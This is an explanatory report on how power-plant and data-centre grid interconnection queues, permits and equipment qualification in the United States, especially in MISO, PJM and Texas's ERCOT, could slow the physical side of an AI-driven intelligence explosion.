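# Permitting and certification delays and the speed of an intelligence explosion

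## What an intelligence explosion needs from the physical world

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, so that progress becomes very fast. Much of that work is research into better training methods, code and chip designs. The rest is building the factories that make AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the electricity supply for both. Developers usually need permits to build these, and engineers test equipment before they rely on it. If AI systems took over all AI research tomorrow, which steps would still have to wait for a permit, a test or a building?

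### The idea and its history

The argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who supposed in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument covers how machines are designed but leaves open how long they take to build. A design for a faster chip, for example, has no effect until somebody makes the chip.

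Part of this loop is already running. According to the *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026, AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much this speeds up research at the AI company Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the gain, according to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research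 right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Experts at a workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly agreed on how far the automation goes, but the question is still disputed, according to CSET's January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI*.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration: slow ones take decades or centuries, moderate ones take months or years, and fast ones take minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff by this test would involve much faster growth than in recent years, when the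 world economy has been growing at a rate that would take more than twenty years to double it.

Few people still expect an intelligence explosion to happen overnight, because experiments and training runs take time. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two remaining camps. One expects an intelligence explosion over three to twelve months, driven by better algorithms. The other expects a gradual acceleration over five to twenty years, driven mostly by chips and robots. A two-year wait for a power connection would last longer than the entire first scenario. In the second, it would be one of many delays, but it would delay the chips and robots that drive most of the progress.

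### Three loops and their time lags

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops through which better AI can lead to better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and the techniques that get more out of a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them), so the same number of factories produces better chips. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more factories, and mine and transport the raw materials.

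| Loop | Main time lag | Rough odds that it accelerates by itself | Room to grow, in factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 to 13 |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then many months to print chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5, with energy captured on Earth |

The last column shows effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. All of these are rough estimates, as Davidson and colleagues say.

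The lags vary a lot within each loop. Developers can make and test some improvements to a finished model in a day, without a new training run. A factory can begin printing a new chip design within weeks if the design needs no new equipment. But manufacturers would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist, which Davidson and colleagues infer from Nvidia's AI chip revenue having doubled about every twelve months. An advance in ASML's machines takes longer still, because the new machine has to be built and installed in a factory before it can print any chips.

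In the table, "accelerates" means that each step of progress arrives sooner than the one before. Whether this happens depends on the returns to effort, *r*, which is the number of times output doubles when the input to a loop doubles. If the output then becomes the next round's input, every doubling comes faster than the last when *r* is above 1, whereas below 1 progress jumps when AI takes over the work and then slows down. For software, Davidson and colleagues estimate *r* at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they give software only even odds of accelerating. For chip technology, computing power per dollar has historically doubled about 5 times for each doubling of research input. That input includes laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, so the figure for thinking alone must be lower. For chip production, *r* starts at about 1, because twice as many robots can build twice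 as many robots, and any improvement the robots make to their own design raises it.

The loops also reinforce one another. Davidson and colleagues put the odds of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip technology loops together, and about 90% for all three.

These odds hold only "absent human bottlenecks like regulation", and the paper states that the true likelihood is lower. The companion essay on how much room each loop has, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), also sets human constraints aside, on the ground that physical limits are easier to analyse. That is a fair simplification, but it leaves out permits, which probably matter most for the loop with the best odds of accelerating, because that loop also needs the most construction.

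How much this omission matters depends on how far software progress can go alone. A software explosion would run on chips already installed, so it could begin without new permits. In Davidson and colleagues' rapid scenario, software improves effective compute by a factor of a million or more, and the resulting technology shortens the lags in the chip loops before progress noticeably slows. In their bumpy scenario, software stalls after improving effective compute by a factor of about a thousand. In their gradual scenario, software and chip technology together are too weak to sustain acceleration. In both the bumpy and gradual scenarios, further progress has to wait for factories and power plants, at least for a while.

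Davidson and colleagues expect innovation to shorten the long lags as AI improves. This is plausible for engineering problems, such as how to build a factory faster, but less obvious where a statute sets the length of a public comment period. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, the research institute where Davidson works, notes that many social and political institutions keep rigid schedules and could fall behind as the rest of the world speeds up. It also predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments than in mathematics or computer science. A materials test that has to run for a year seems closer to the slow experiments. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on AI-driven growth in physical production, similarly says that AI could in principle direct human workers to much higher output quite quickly, but that the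 actual pace depends on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

Strict rules in one country might also move construction elsewhere, so an American delay would not necessarily be a global one. Davidson and colleagues think that an explosion involving all three loops would be more likely to draw in China and the Gulf states, partly because they regulate industry more permissively.

### From electricity to a running data centre

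Power is the first thing a large AI data centre needs, and its availability largely determines where companies build. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a primer by the research group Epoch AI, uses the example of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, which will need roughly one gigawatt of power, about as much as the city of Seattle, and take about two years to build.

Developers can draw this power from the public grid, generate it on site, or do both. Abilene starts with its own gas plant and connects to the grid later to expand. For grid power, a proposed power plant joins the generator queue, the list of plants waiting for study and connection, while the data centre joins a separate large-load queue for big electricity users. On-site generation avoids much of this queueing but makes the developer subject to air pollution law. Title V of the US Clean Air Act imposes major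 permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that diesel generators big enough for a gigawatt data centre could reach that threshold within a few hours of operation, which effectively restricts diesel to backup power.

The chips also need a building with cooling. A rack of Nvidia's AI chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, so air alone cannot carry the heat away. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which large chillers outside the building then cool. An operator who wanted to discharge the hot water into a river would be subject to the Clean Water Act.

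Supplying the chips takes more steps. The chip factory needs its own permits and takes years to build, though how many depends heavily on the country. Its engineers then have to show that each tool and manufacturing process meets specification before they sell the chips. Once the chips reach the data centre, workers install the racks and connect the network. Epoch AI assumes 150 days for this work, from a finished roof to first operation, and sets a later date if the power or cooling equipment is not yet there.

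The gates along this route differ in who can open them:

- A permit or licence is legal permission from a public authority to build or operate something. American usage tends towards "permit" for emissions and building work and "licence" for running a nuclear reactor.
- Interconnection is the process of joining the grid. For a power plant it ends in an interconnection agreement, a contract that lets the plant connect and settles who pays for upgrades. The grid company first has to study what the new plant would do to the network, and sometimes has to build new lines.
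- Qualification is testing that shows a tool, process or part meets its specification before it goes into regular use. Often the manufacturer or its customer runs the tests, and no public authority has to consent.

Even a project that has all its permits can be delayed because it has no power line or, if it has power, because a part has not finished its tests.

Published building times leave out some of these waits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks take 1 to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, though the shortest figure is a company's projection. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. But Epoch AI starts counting when it can see land clearing or construction in satellite images or local permits, so its figures exclude any time a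 developer spent before that on a permit application or in a queue. This makes them weak evidence of how long companies wait for permission to start, though they are good evidence of how fast companies build.

### Critical path, latency and throughput

Many of the waits run side by side, so adding them all up would give far too long a total. The chain of steps that sets a project's finishing date is called the critical path. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build and its grid connection takes four, and both start on the same day. The data centre opens after four years, even if robots halve the construction time. If the grid company cuts its part to three years, the data centre opens a year earlier. Once the connection takes less than two years, construction becomes the critical path, and using robots to build faster brings the opening forward. For the same reason, a site that makes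 its own power, as with Abilene's gas plant, can open before its grid connection is ready.

Latency is how long one project takes, and throughput is how much capacity developers finish each year. Long latency doesn't reduce throughput if enough projects started early enough. If developers start ten one-gigawatt data centres every year and each takes four years, nothing opens for the first four years. After that, ten gigawatts open every year, with forty more in progress. If each project took only two years, ten gigawatts would still open every year after the initial wait.

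The wait matters when plans change. Suppose AI suddenly becomes far more valuable and developers start thirty data centres a year instead of ten. With a four-year latency, openings stay at ten a year for four more years before rising to thirty, while with a two-year latency they rise after two. An intelligence explosion would change plans greatly, and the change might keep growing, so models of growth under delay have to include the whole schedule of starts as well as the latency.

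A queue can also cap throughput. If a grid company has the staff to study only six projects a year, at most six can get through, and additional applications only lengthen the wait. Faster paperwork by the applicants would make the queue longer without increasing the number of projects studied each year.

In the near term, much depends on the projects developers have already begun. Epoch AI's primer estimated that American AI data centres used about 5 gigawatts of power and projected that they would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. If AI systems took over AI research partway through a build-out of that size, new data centres would keep opening for a year or two using permits and grid connections that developers had applied for long before.

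## Connecting power plants to the grid: the American generator queues

Data centres that open after that first wave will need new power plants, and in the United States a large plant must pass through the generator queue before it can supply the grid. The typical plant that opened in 2024 took 55 months from its first request to connect until it began operating, more than four times the length of a one-year intelligence explosion.

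### One project's route through the queue

Suppose a developer wants to build a 200-megawatt solar farm in Iowa. Local utilities own the power lines there, but MISO, one of seven regional grid operators in the United States, operates them as one system. Its region runs down the middle of the country to Louisiana. The developer sends MISO an interconnection request with technical data, a deposit and proof of control over the land. MISO checks the application and puts the project into a cluster, a group of projects that its engineers study together. *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation* (Westphal, 2025) lists how long MISO plans to spend on each later step.

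| Step | Planned days | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | About 100 | First system impact study, with a preliminary cost estimate for grid upgrades |
| Phase 2 | About 105 | Revised system impact study, and a facilities study of the connection |
| Phase 3 | About 60 | Final system impact study, and a facilities study of upgrades to the wider network |
| Agreement | About 108 | Both sides negotiate, sign and file the interconnection agreement |

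In a system impact study, engineers add the cluster's plants to a computer model of the grid and calculate how much power would flow through each line, including after another line or generator fails. Where something overloads, they add an upgrade to the model, such as a heavier cable or a new transformer, and rerun it until no overloads remain. In a facilities study, they work out the design and cost of the equipment in more detail.

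Between phases, the developer sees the latest cost estimate and decides whether to put down more money or leave the queue. A developer who stays to the end signs the interconnection agreement. The line owners then build the upgrades, the developer builds the solar farm, and the farm reaches commercial operation when it starts selling power regularly.

The planned steps in MISO's cycle add up to 373 days. In practice, Westphal says, the cycles take three to four years, and only about 20% of applications reach an agreement.

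The two facts are connected, because a withdrawal affects every developer who shares an upgrade. Suppose three plants together would overload a line, and their developers would split the $90 million cost of upgrading it equally. If one developer withdraws, the line may no longer need the upgrade, and the other two owe nothing. If it still needs the upgrade, they owe $45 million each instead of $30 million. Engineers have to run the study again to find out. If the bill rises, a second developer may withdraw, which means another study.

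Each cluster's model includes plants and upgrades from earlier clusters, so a late withdrawal also changes the starting point for projects that applied years afterwards. According to Westphal, late withdrawals from MISO's 2019 to 2021 clusters forced restudies and kept MISO from processing the next clusters.

Developers could avoid much of this if they knew the cost of connecting before they applied. In most regions they don't, as Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026), in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report*, explain. Joining the queue is how a developer finds out whether a site is affordable, so many apply, look at the estimate and leave. (The trade association Advanced Energy United, whose members include clean energy developers, commissioned the report, so it mostly takes the customers' side.)

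### How long the wait is

The median time from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation rose from 22 months for plants that opened in 2008 to 36 months for 2015 and 55 months for 2024, according to *Queued Up*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025). The laboratory's July 2026 update puts the median at over five years for 2025, according to the American Public Power Association. The median time to reach a signed agreement was well over three years.

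The time from agreement to operation has also grown. Rand and colleagues found a median of 11 months for plants that opened in 2007, 19 months for 2015 and 35 months for 2024. Compared with the 55-month total, this suggests that more than half of the wait for the 2024 plants came after the grid operator had finished its studies, and faster studies would not shorten that part. The split is rough because the two medians come from different samples.

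Large plants also wait longer than small ones. Among plants that opened between 2010 and 2024, the median wait was 18 months for those under 5 megawatts and 56 months for those of 200 megawatts or more, the size that would matter most to a large data centre.

At the end of 2025, 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting in the queues, compared with a total capacity of about 1,320 gigawatts at all American power plants a year earlier. The queue total overstates how much power the grid operators are holding back. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. Even after signing an agreement, developers withdraw more than 40% of the capacity. At that 13% rate, fewer than 300 of the 2,061 gigawatts would be built, although projects that have already survived some of the studies probably have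 better odds.

These statistics rest on incomplete records. Rand and colleagues had operating dates for only 72% of completed plants. They had agreement dates for 61% of the projects with agreements, but for only 15% of those in PJM, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Their figure for the time from agreement to operation comes from 1,161 of 4,432 plants. More than half of the 2024 sample for the full wait came from Texas, where connection is relatively fast, and the sample includes no plants from MISO or New England. So the national median could well be higher than 55 months.

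The medians also include only plants that have opened, not projects that are still waiting. A plant that opened in 2024 after 55 months applied around 2020, before any of the recent reforms. Developers sometimes split, merge or refile their requests, which makes the starting date unclear.

More recent data point to an improvement. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5 years in 2025. Interconnection.fyi collects the queue data for Berkeley Lab, so the two series should be broadly comparable. Still, half a year is a short period, and a few more Texan plants in the sample could explain part of the drop.

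The time projects spend in the queue before withdrawing may be a better early sign. The median was 21 months for projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026, compared with 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. Earlier withdrawals help the projects behind them because they disrupt fewer studies.

Total queue size is a less useful measure. For June 2026, Interconnection.fyi counts 1,919 gigawatts and S&P Global (2026) counts 1,740, a gap more than twice as large as the fall that Interconnection.fyi recorded over the first half of the year. Electricity supply depends on how much gets built. By Interconnection.fyi's count, about 50 gigawatts reached commercial operation in 2025, while developers withdrew 733.

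### What Order 2023 and PJM's new cycle changed

Under the old rules, many grid operators studied projects one at a time in the order they applied. A place in line was cheap, so developers had reason to apply early and submit many applications. In July 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, tried to fix this with Order 2023. The order requires grid operators to study projects in clusters and prioritize those that are ready. Developers have to pay larger deposits and show control of 90% of their site when they apply, rising to 100% by the facilities study.

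The order also requires grid operators to finish studies by set deadlines or pay penalties. Previously they only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time. They must also publish maps of spare grid capacity, so that developers can rule out some hopeless sites without applying. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, does not have to follow the order because it is outside FERC's jurisdiction.

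Interconnection.fyi credits the order with the earlier withdrawals, but in June 2026 Campbell and colleagues saw no strong evidence yet that connection had become faster. They expect the higher deposits to reduce restudies but not end them, because developers still learn their costs only after joining the queue. Most regional operators had also moved to clusters before the order took effect, so its effect is hard to separate from that of their own changes.

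In one of the largest changes, PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and worked through older ones in two transition cycles. PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) gives average study times as of July 2026.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition Cycle 1: projects | 306 | 216 | 130 |
| Transition Cycle 1: system impact study | 120 days | 183 days | 152 days |
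| Transition Cycle 1: facilities study | None | 136 days | 152 days |
| Transition Cycle 2: projects | 450 | 270 | Not finished |
| Transition Cycle 2: system impact study | 117 days | 185 days | Not finished |
| Transition Cycle 2: facilities study | None | 185 days | Not finished |

The three system impact studies in PJM's Transition Cycle 1 add up to 455 days. But Phase 1 began in January 2024, and PJM lists the post-agreement period as starting on 21 December 2025, about 700 days later. The decision periods between phases and the work of settling the agreements presumably took up the other eight months or so. Better simulation software would not shorten that part, although simpler contracts might.

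The second cycle began with almost 50% more projects than the first, but its system impact studies took the same time to within three days. The Phase 2 facilities studies took longer, 185 days instead of 136, but no longer than the system impact study in the same phase. The most likely explanation for the steady times is that PJM works to a timetable and adds the staff and software needed to meet it. Campbell and colleagues credit new staff and software for PJM meeting its schedule. If PJM works this way, better tools first increase throughput, because more projects fit into a cycle. Latency falls only when PJM also shortens the timetable.

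The first regular cycle, Cycle 1, is under way. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that developers proposed 811 projects and PJM accepted 715, totaling 201.5 gigawatts, about half of it gas. PJM designed the cycle to take one to two years, which would be much faster than the median of more than three years. It expects agreements in 2028.

PJM also says that no backlog remains, which is true only in a narrow sense. It required developers who had filed in 2022 and 2023 under the old process to apply again, and in May 2026 it removed the 353 projects that had not reapplied. A developer who first applied in 2022, reapplied in 2026 and signs in 2028 will have waited six years for an agreement, but the statistics will probably show only the two years since the new request.

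### Automating the studies

The most striking evidence that software can speed up these studies comes from MISO. In March 2025, FERC commissioner David Rosner wrote to six grid operators about SUGAR, a program from Pearl Street Technologies that had reproduced a large cluster study in 10 days. The manual study had taken nearly two years, and the results were largely similar. SUGAR builds the grid model from the project data, finds the overloads, picks upgrades using MISO's published rules, checks that they work and divides up the costs.

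The comparison is real but covers only part of the study process. In a question-and-answer document published by the Energy Systems Integration Group, ESIG (2025), MISO and Pearl Street explain that the manual baseline of about 600 days covers only Phase 1 of the 2021 cluster, excluding Phase 2 and all restudies. SUGAR also does not automate the stability studies in the later phases, in which engineers simulate whether generators keep running together in the moments after a fault. At the time, MISO had no plans to use the program in Phases 2 and 3. Within Phase 1, though, SUGAR's results were a 99.2% match to MISO's earlier analysis.

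MISO has since used SUGAR on live clusters. The 2022 cluster, with 778 requests, entered MISO's process in March 2023, but its Phase 1 results were not final until July 2025, after SUGAR had resolved problems that were holding up the study indefinitely. For the 2023 cluster, with 351 requests, Phase 1 took about 90 days, compared with more than two years for earlier clusters.

The 10-day test repeated a study that people had already completed. A live study takes longer, at 90 days, because MISO and the owners of the lines still review the results, and developers can propose cheaper upgrades. MISO schedules 100 days for Phase 1, so automation has brought this phase back to about its planned length but not yet far below it.

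The whole process has not sped up nearly as much. By June 2026, MISO had pushed back its schedule for the 2022, 2023 and 2025 clusters every month since January, according to Campbell and colleagues, who say the 2021 and 2022 clusters appear stuck. The later phases now limit how fast the process can go. Once MISO is back on its 373-day schedule, even an instant Phase 1 would save only 100 days. MISO aims for a one-year process by the 2028 cycle, according to S&P Global.

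Some developers also doubt the quality of the automated results. They have to use the Phase 1 cost estimate to decide whether to continue, and they face an automatic penalty if they withdraw later. If the program picks an upgrade that the line's owner then rejects, the cost changes after developers have committed money, and fixing the error in Phase 2 could use up the time saved in Phase 1. Campbell and colleagues expect these doubts to last until developers can compare the first estimates with the final bills for an entire cluster.

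Nothing here fundamentally prevents automation. A stability study is a simulation too, and a capable AI system could probably automate it and choose upgrades more carefully than fixed rules do. It could also rerun a study within hours of a project withdrawing. The remaining steps would be those that require agreement. The developer would have to agree to pay, the owner of the lines would have to accept the design, and both would have to sign.

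SPP, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains, has had similar results with narrower tasks. It cut the time to build its starting grid model from 12 weeks to two, and the average time to process an application from 10 hours to five. SPP gives automation much of the credit for clearing its backlog in September 2025. Even so, the cluster it began studying in December 2025 is not expected to produce agreements until May 2027.

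PJM is using AI earlier in the process. HyperQ, a tool from Google's sister company Tapestry, searches application documents and flags sections that PJM's staff need to examine more closely. PJM (2026) expects it to reduce study times and will evaluate its effect during Cycle 1, but has not yet published any measured saving. When the project began in April 2025, a PJM executive told Utility Dive that it was too early to quantify the benefit.

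The dates of Cycle 1 put an upper limit on the time HyperQ could have saved. PJM closed the application window on 27 April 2026 and announced the accepted projects 14 weeks later, on 3 August. If HyperQ had made the review instant, the cycle would have started about three months sooner, a useful but small saving in a process that ends in 2028.

### Changing the rules instead

Grid operators have also found ways to speed things up without new software, the simplest being to let some projects skip the line. MISO now runs a fast track that is limited to 15 projects each quarter and 68 overall, and it finishes the studies in months. A state regulator or similar body has to confirm that the area needs the plant, and the plant has to open by June 2030. The first ten projects totaled 5.3 gigawatts, mostly gas.

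This shows that a large plant can get through the studies quickly when officials consider it urgent. Governments could presumably do the same for plants that supply data centres if they came to see AI as urgent. But a fast track helps only as long as most projects are not on it. Developers in the ordinary queue also complain that fast-tracked projects could use up spare grid capacity and trigger more restudies.

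Under a more ambitious reform, SPP will plan and approve new transmission lines first and then charge each plant a fixed fee per megawatt to connect where the grid has room. Developers would know most of the cost before applying, so they would have little reason to enter the queue just to learn the price. SPP expects to get from the close of applications to a signed agreement in 180 days. The approach is untested, and too high a fee would put developers off.

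Texas goes furthest. Its grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, an approach called "connect and manage". If a line is full, ERCOT tells some plants to reduce their output. Since 2010, requests in Texas have taken an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement, compared with 35 months for the closest equivalent elsewhere. Developers in Texas have completed 22% of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2019, compared with 9% in California and 8% in New York. The drawback is that plants in areas with crowded lines, such as West Texas, sometimes cannot sell all their power.

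Other regions nominally offer a similar option, in which a plant gets no guarantee that the grid can carry its power at busy times. *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?*, by Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, compared this option with ordinary service using about 4,500 cost studies and more than 36,000 requests, and found it neither cheaper nor faster. The option saved money only when the study required no upgrades, and the share of such cases has fallen from 80% to 10% as the grid has filled up. The paper attributes these results to restrictive study methods rather than to the idea itself. To copy the Texan result, another region would therefore have to change how it studies plants as well as what it promises them.

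### Why plants stall after the agreement

A plant with a signed agreement may still be delayed or never built. PJM has 51 gigawatts of generation with signed agreements, but it says developers are not building many of these projects, and that state permits and supply chain backlogs are slowing others. In March 2026, MISO's region had 75.6 gigawatts with signed agreements that had not yet opened.

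MISO has broken down the causes of delay, as Campbell and colleagues report:

| Cause of delay after the agreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Owners of transmission lines | 40% |
| Regulation | 18% |
| Contracts to sell the power | 11% |
| Supply chains | 8% |
| Economics | 8% |
| Other | 15% |

The largest share belongs to the companies that have to design and build the grid upgrades. In one large project, MISO and SPP have planned five high-voltage lines along their shared border, under a framework that FERC approved in November 2024. They expect the lines to enter service between 2031 and 2034, and together the lines should make room for 28.6 gigawatts of new plants.

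Grid upgrades can be built on time. SPP checks progress every quarter and reports that its line owners have mostly met their deadlines. Other grid operators publish too little to show whether the owner, a permit or a missing part delayed an upgrade. Campbell and colleagues want all operators to report the causes of delays in the same way.

Regulatory delays are mostly delays in getting state and local permits, which grid operators do not control. A developer needs permission to use the land as well as to connect to the grid, and neighbours may object. Between 2018 and 2023, developers cancelled at least 30% of large wind and solar projects during siting, largely because of local opposition and zoning rules.

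The queue itself causes some of the contract problems. A developer usually needs a customer who has agreed to buy the power, and when the studies take years, the two sides often have to renegotiate the price. Faster studies would therefore also remove some of the delay after the interconnection agreement. Solar plants that have opened in California since 2018 typically took over four years to do so after signing that agreement, mainly because of delays with buyers, permits and transmission lines.

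At the end of 2025, projects with a draft or signed agreement totaled 536 gigawatts nationally, more than ten times the capacity that started operating that year. If AI companies suddenly wanted far more electricity, these projects would be the quickest to build, and most of them have little left to gain from faster studies. Higher demand would help the projects waiting for a buyer, but those waiting for a new line would still depend on how fast the line's owner can get permits and equipment and finish building it.

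## Connecting data centres to the grid: Texas and the federal orders of 2026

A data centre joins the grid as a customer, so its application process and queue are separate from those for power plants. Its developer applies to the company that owns the local power lines. In most of the United States, state regulators rather than FERC decide how utilities serve their customers. Order 2023 set national rules for connecting power plants, but there is still no equivalent for large customers.

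This mattered little while new customers were small. PJM now expects its peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with 30 of those from data centres, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). One Ohio utility forecasts over 6.3 gigawatts of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its peak.

### What the grid operator has to check

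As with a power plant, engineers check whether the data centre would overload any lines. A new solar farm strains the lines when it produces a lot of power, whereas a data centre strains them when other customers are also using a lot of power. In its current study, the Texas grid operator ERCOT models the grid for each summer from 2028 to 2032, and tests a summer peak, a period with no solar power, and an autumn peak that allows for maintenance (*Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope*, 2026).

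The engineers also need to know how the data centre responds to faults on the grid. If lightning strikes a power line, the voltage can dip for a fraction of a second, and a data centre may protect its computers by switching to its own batteries and generators. If many data centres do this at once, the grid suddenly loses a large part of its demand while the power plants keep producing, which can destabilize the whole system. To study this problem, engineers need a dynamic model from each developer, a mathematical description of how the site's equipment reacts to such disturbances. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026, PJM and NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, sent FERC separate proposals for rules on computing loads.

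Even if the lines can carry the power, there may not be enough power plants to supply it on the hottest day of the year. Concerned about this, FERC gave PJM 30 days to report how it would ensure enough generation for new large customers.

### The Texas queue

By mid-2026, large users had asked to connect 438 gigawatts of new demand in Texas, nearly 90% of it for data centres, according to ERCOT (2026). A large user here means a single site that draws at least 75 megawatts, enough to power about 18,750 Texan homes at peak hours. The requests added up to about five times the record demand on ERCOT's grid, which was 85.5 gigawatts in August 2023.

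By August, the queue had grown to 474 gigawatts, more than five times the record demand Texas had set in July, according to Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

Developers will probably never build most of the projects in the August queue. At 90%, the data centres in the queue would need about 427 gigawatts, about fourteen times Epoch AI's highest projection for all American AI data centres in late 2027. Some of the requests are for later years, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Experts told Utility Dive that much of the queue may be speculative or duplicate.

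Companies file duplicate requests when they don't know where they can get power first. If a company wants one 500-megawatt data centre and applies at four sites, the queue grows by 2 gigawatts, and the company drops three of the requests once it has a good answer on the fourth. A speculative developer may have no customer, but an early place in the queue could still be worth having, because land with a grid connection is worth much more than land without one. Both strategies make sense when applying is cheap. They also lengthen the wait, which gives everyone else a reason to apply earlier and at more sites.

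This makes the grid hard to plan. If the operator takes the requests at face value, it may plan expensive lines that nobody needs, and other customers may have to pay for them. If it discounts the requests too heavily, the lines will not have enough capacity for the data centres that do get built.

### Batch Zero

ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) explains that the companies that own the power lines used to study each large customer individually. With more than 1,800 projects waiting, this stopped working because each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along. Engineers then had to start again, as they do in the generator queues when a developer withdraws.

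ERCOT therefore designed a review called Batch Zero, in which it studies all eligible large users together. ERCOT says it is the first American grid operator to do this for customers. It held more than 80 meetings over several months to write the rules, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state regulator, approved them on 18 June 2026.

The rules sort projects into three groups. "Base load" projects have been studied enough to keep the capacity those studies established. "Studied load" projects have completed some of the process, and the joint study will determine whether they get all the power they requested, part of it, or none for now. Excluded projects must wait for a later batch, which opens for applications in summer 2027.

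| Step in Batch Zero | Date planned in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| First deadline for developers' studies and documents | 10 July 2026 |
| ERCOT sorts the projects into groups | 7 August 2026 |
| ERCOT tells each project how much power it can have | Spring 2027 |
| Developers post financial security and prove control of their sites | June 2027 |
| ERCOT publishes the final plan for grid upgrades | Autumn 2027 |

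So even on schedule, a developer would have waited about nine months to learn how much power the grid could supply. The line owners would have received the final list of upgrades more than a year after the July deadline, and would then have had to build them.

Batch Zero is also meant to filter out speculators. Depending on their group, developers must show that they control the land, have ordered equipment with long delivery times, or have signed binding contracts with builders. They must disclose similar requests they have made elsewhere, which should expose some duplicates. They must also post $50,000 per megawatt, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. For a one-gigawatt site that is $50 million, which is probably enough to deter a developer with no customer but is very little compared with the cost of the chips.

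### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centres in ERCOT's process and said that no more of them could move forward until it was finished, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). Regulators were to examine each project's ownership, public incentives, expected power and water use, and plans for dealing with its effects on neighbours. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that regulators could refuse to connect projects that did not meet the requirements.

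ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency facilities of 75 megawatts or more to switch on. Factories and other large users could still get approval, as could data centres below 75 megawatts.

The audit has two parts. In the first, ERCOT verifies that the projects in Batch Zero are eligible, partly by visiting some sites. The batch has 250 to 300 projects with about 200 gigawatts of demand, more than twice the July record, according to Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*. ERCOT had already planned these checks, but the governor's order moved them ahead of the grid study. The second part is a new community impact review, which also covers smaller facilities, down to 25 megawatts. Altogether, ERCOT planned to question more than 400 data centres, according to Weber (2026), in *ERCOT to survey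 more than 400 data centers*.

The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data centre demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). The estimate is only a rough guide because it appeared three days after the governor's order, before ERCOT had announced how long the audit would take.

Parts of the process continued. On 3 September, ERCOT sent out provisional classifications for Batch Zero, which developers could dispute. On 18 September, the Public Utility Commission adopted permanent standards for connecting large users. DiGangi (2026) reports in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that the commission softened its March proposal by dropping a non-refundable fee and giving developers longer to reach their milestones for switching on. The longer deadlines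 will help serious developers whose construction runs late, but dropping the fee also makes speculative requests cheaper.

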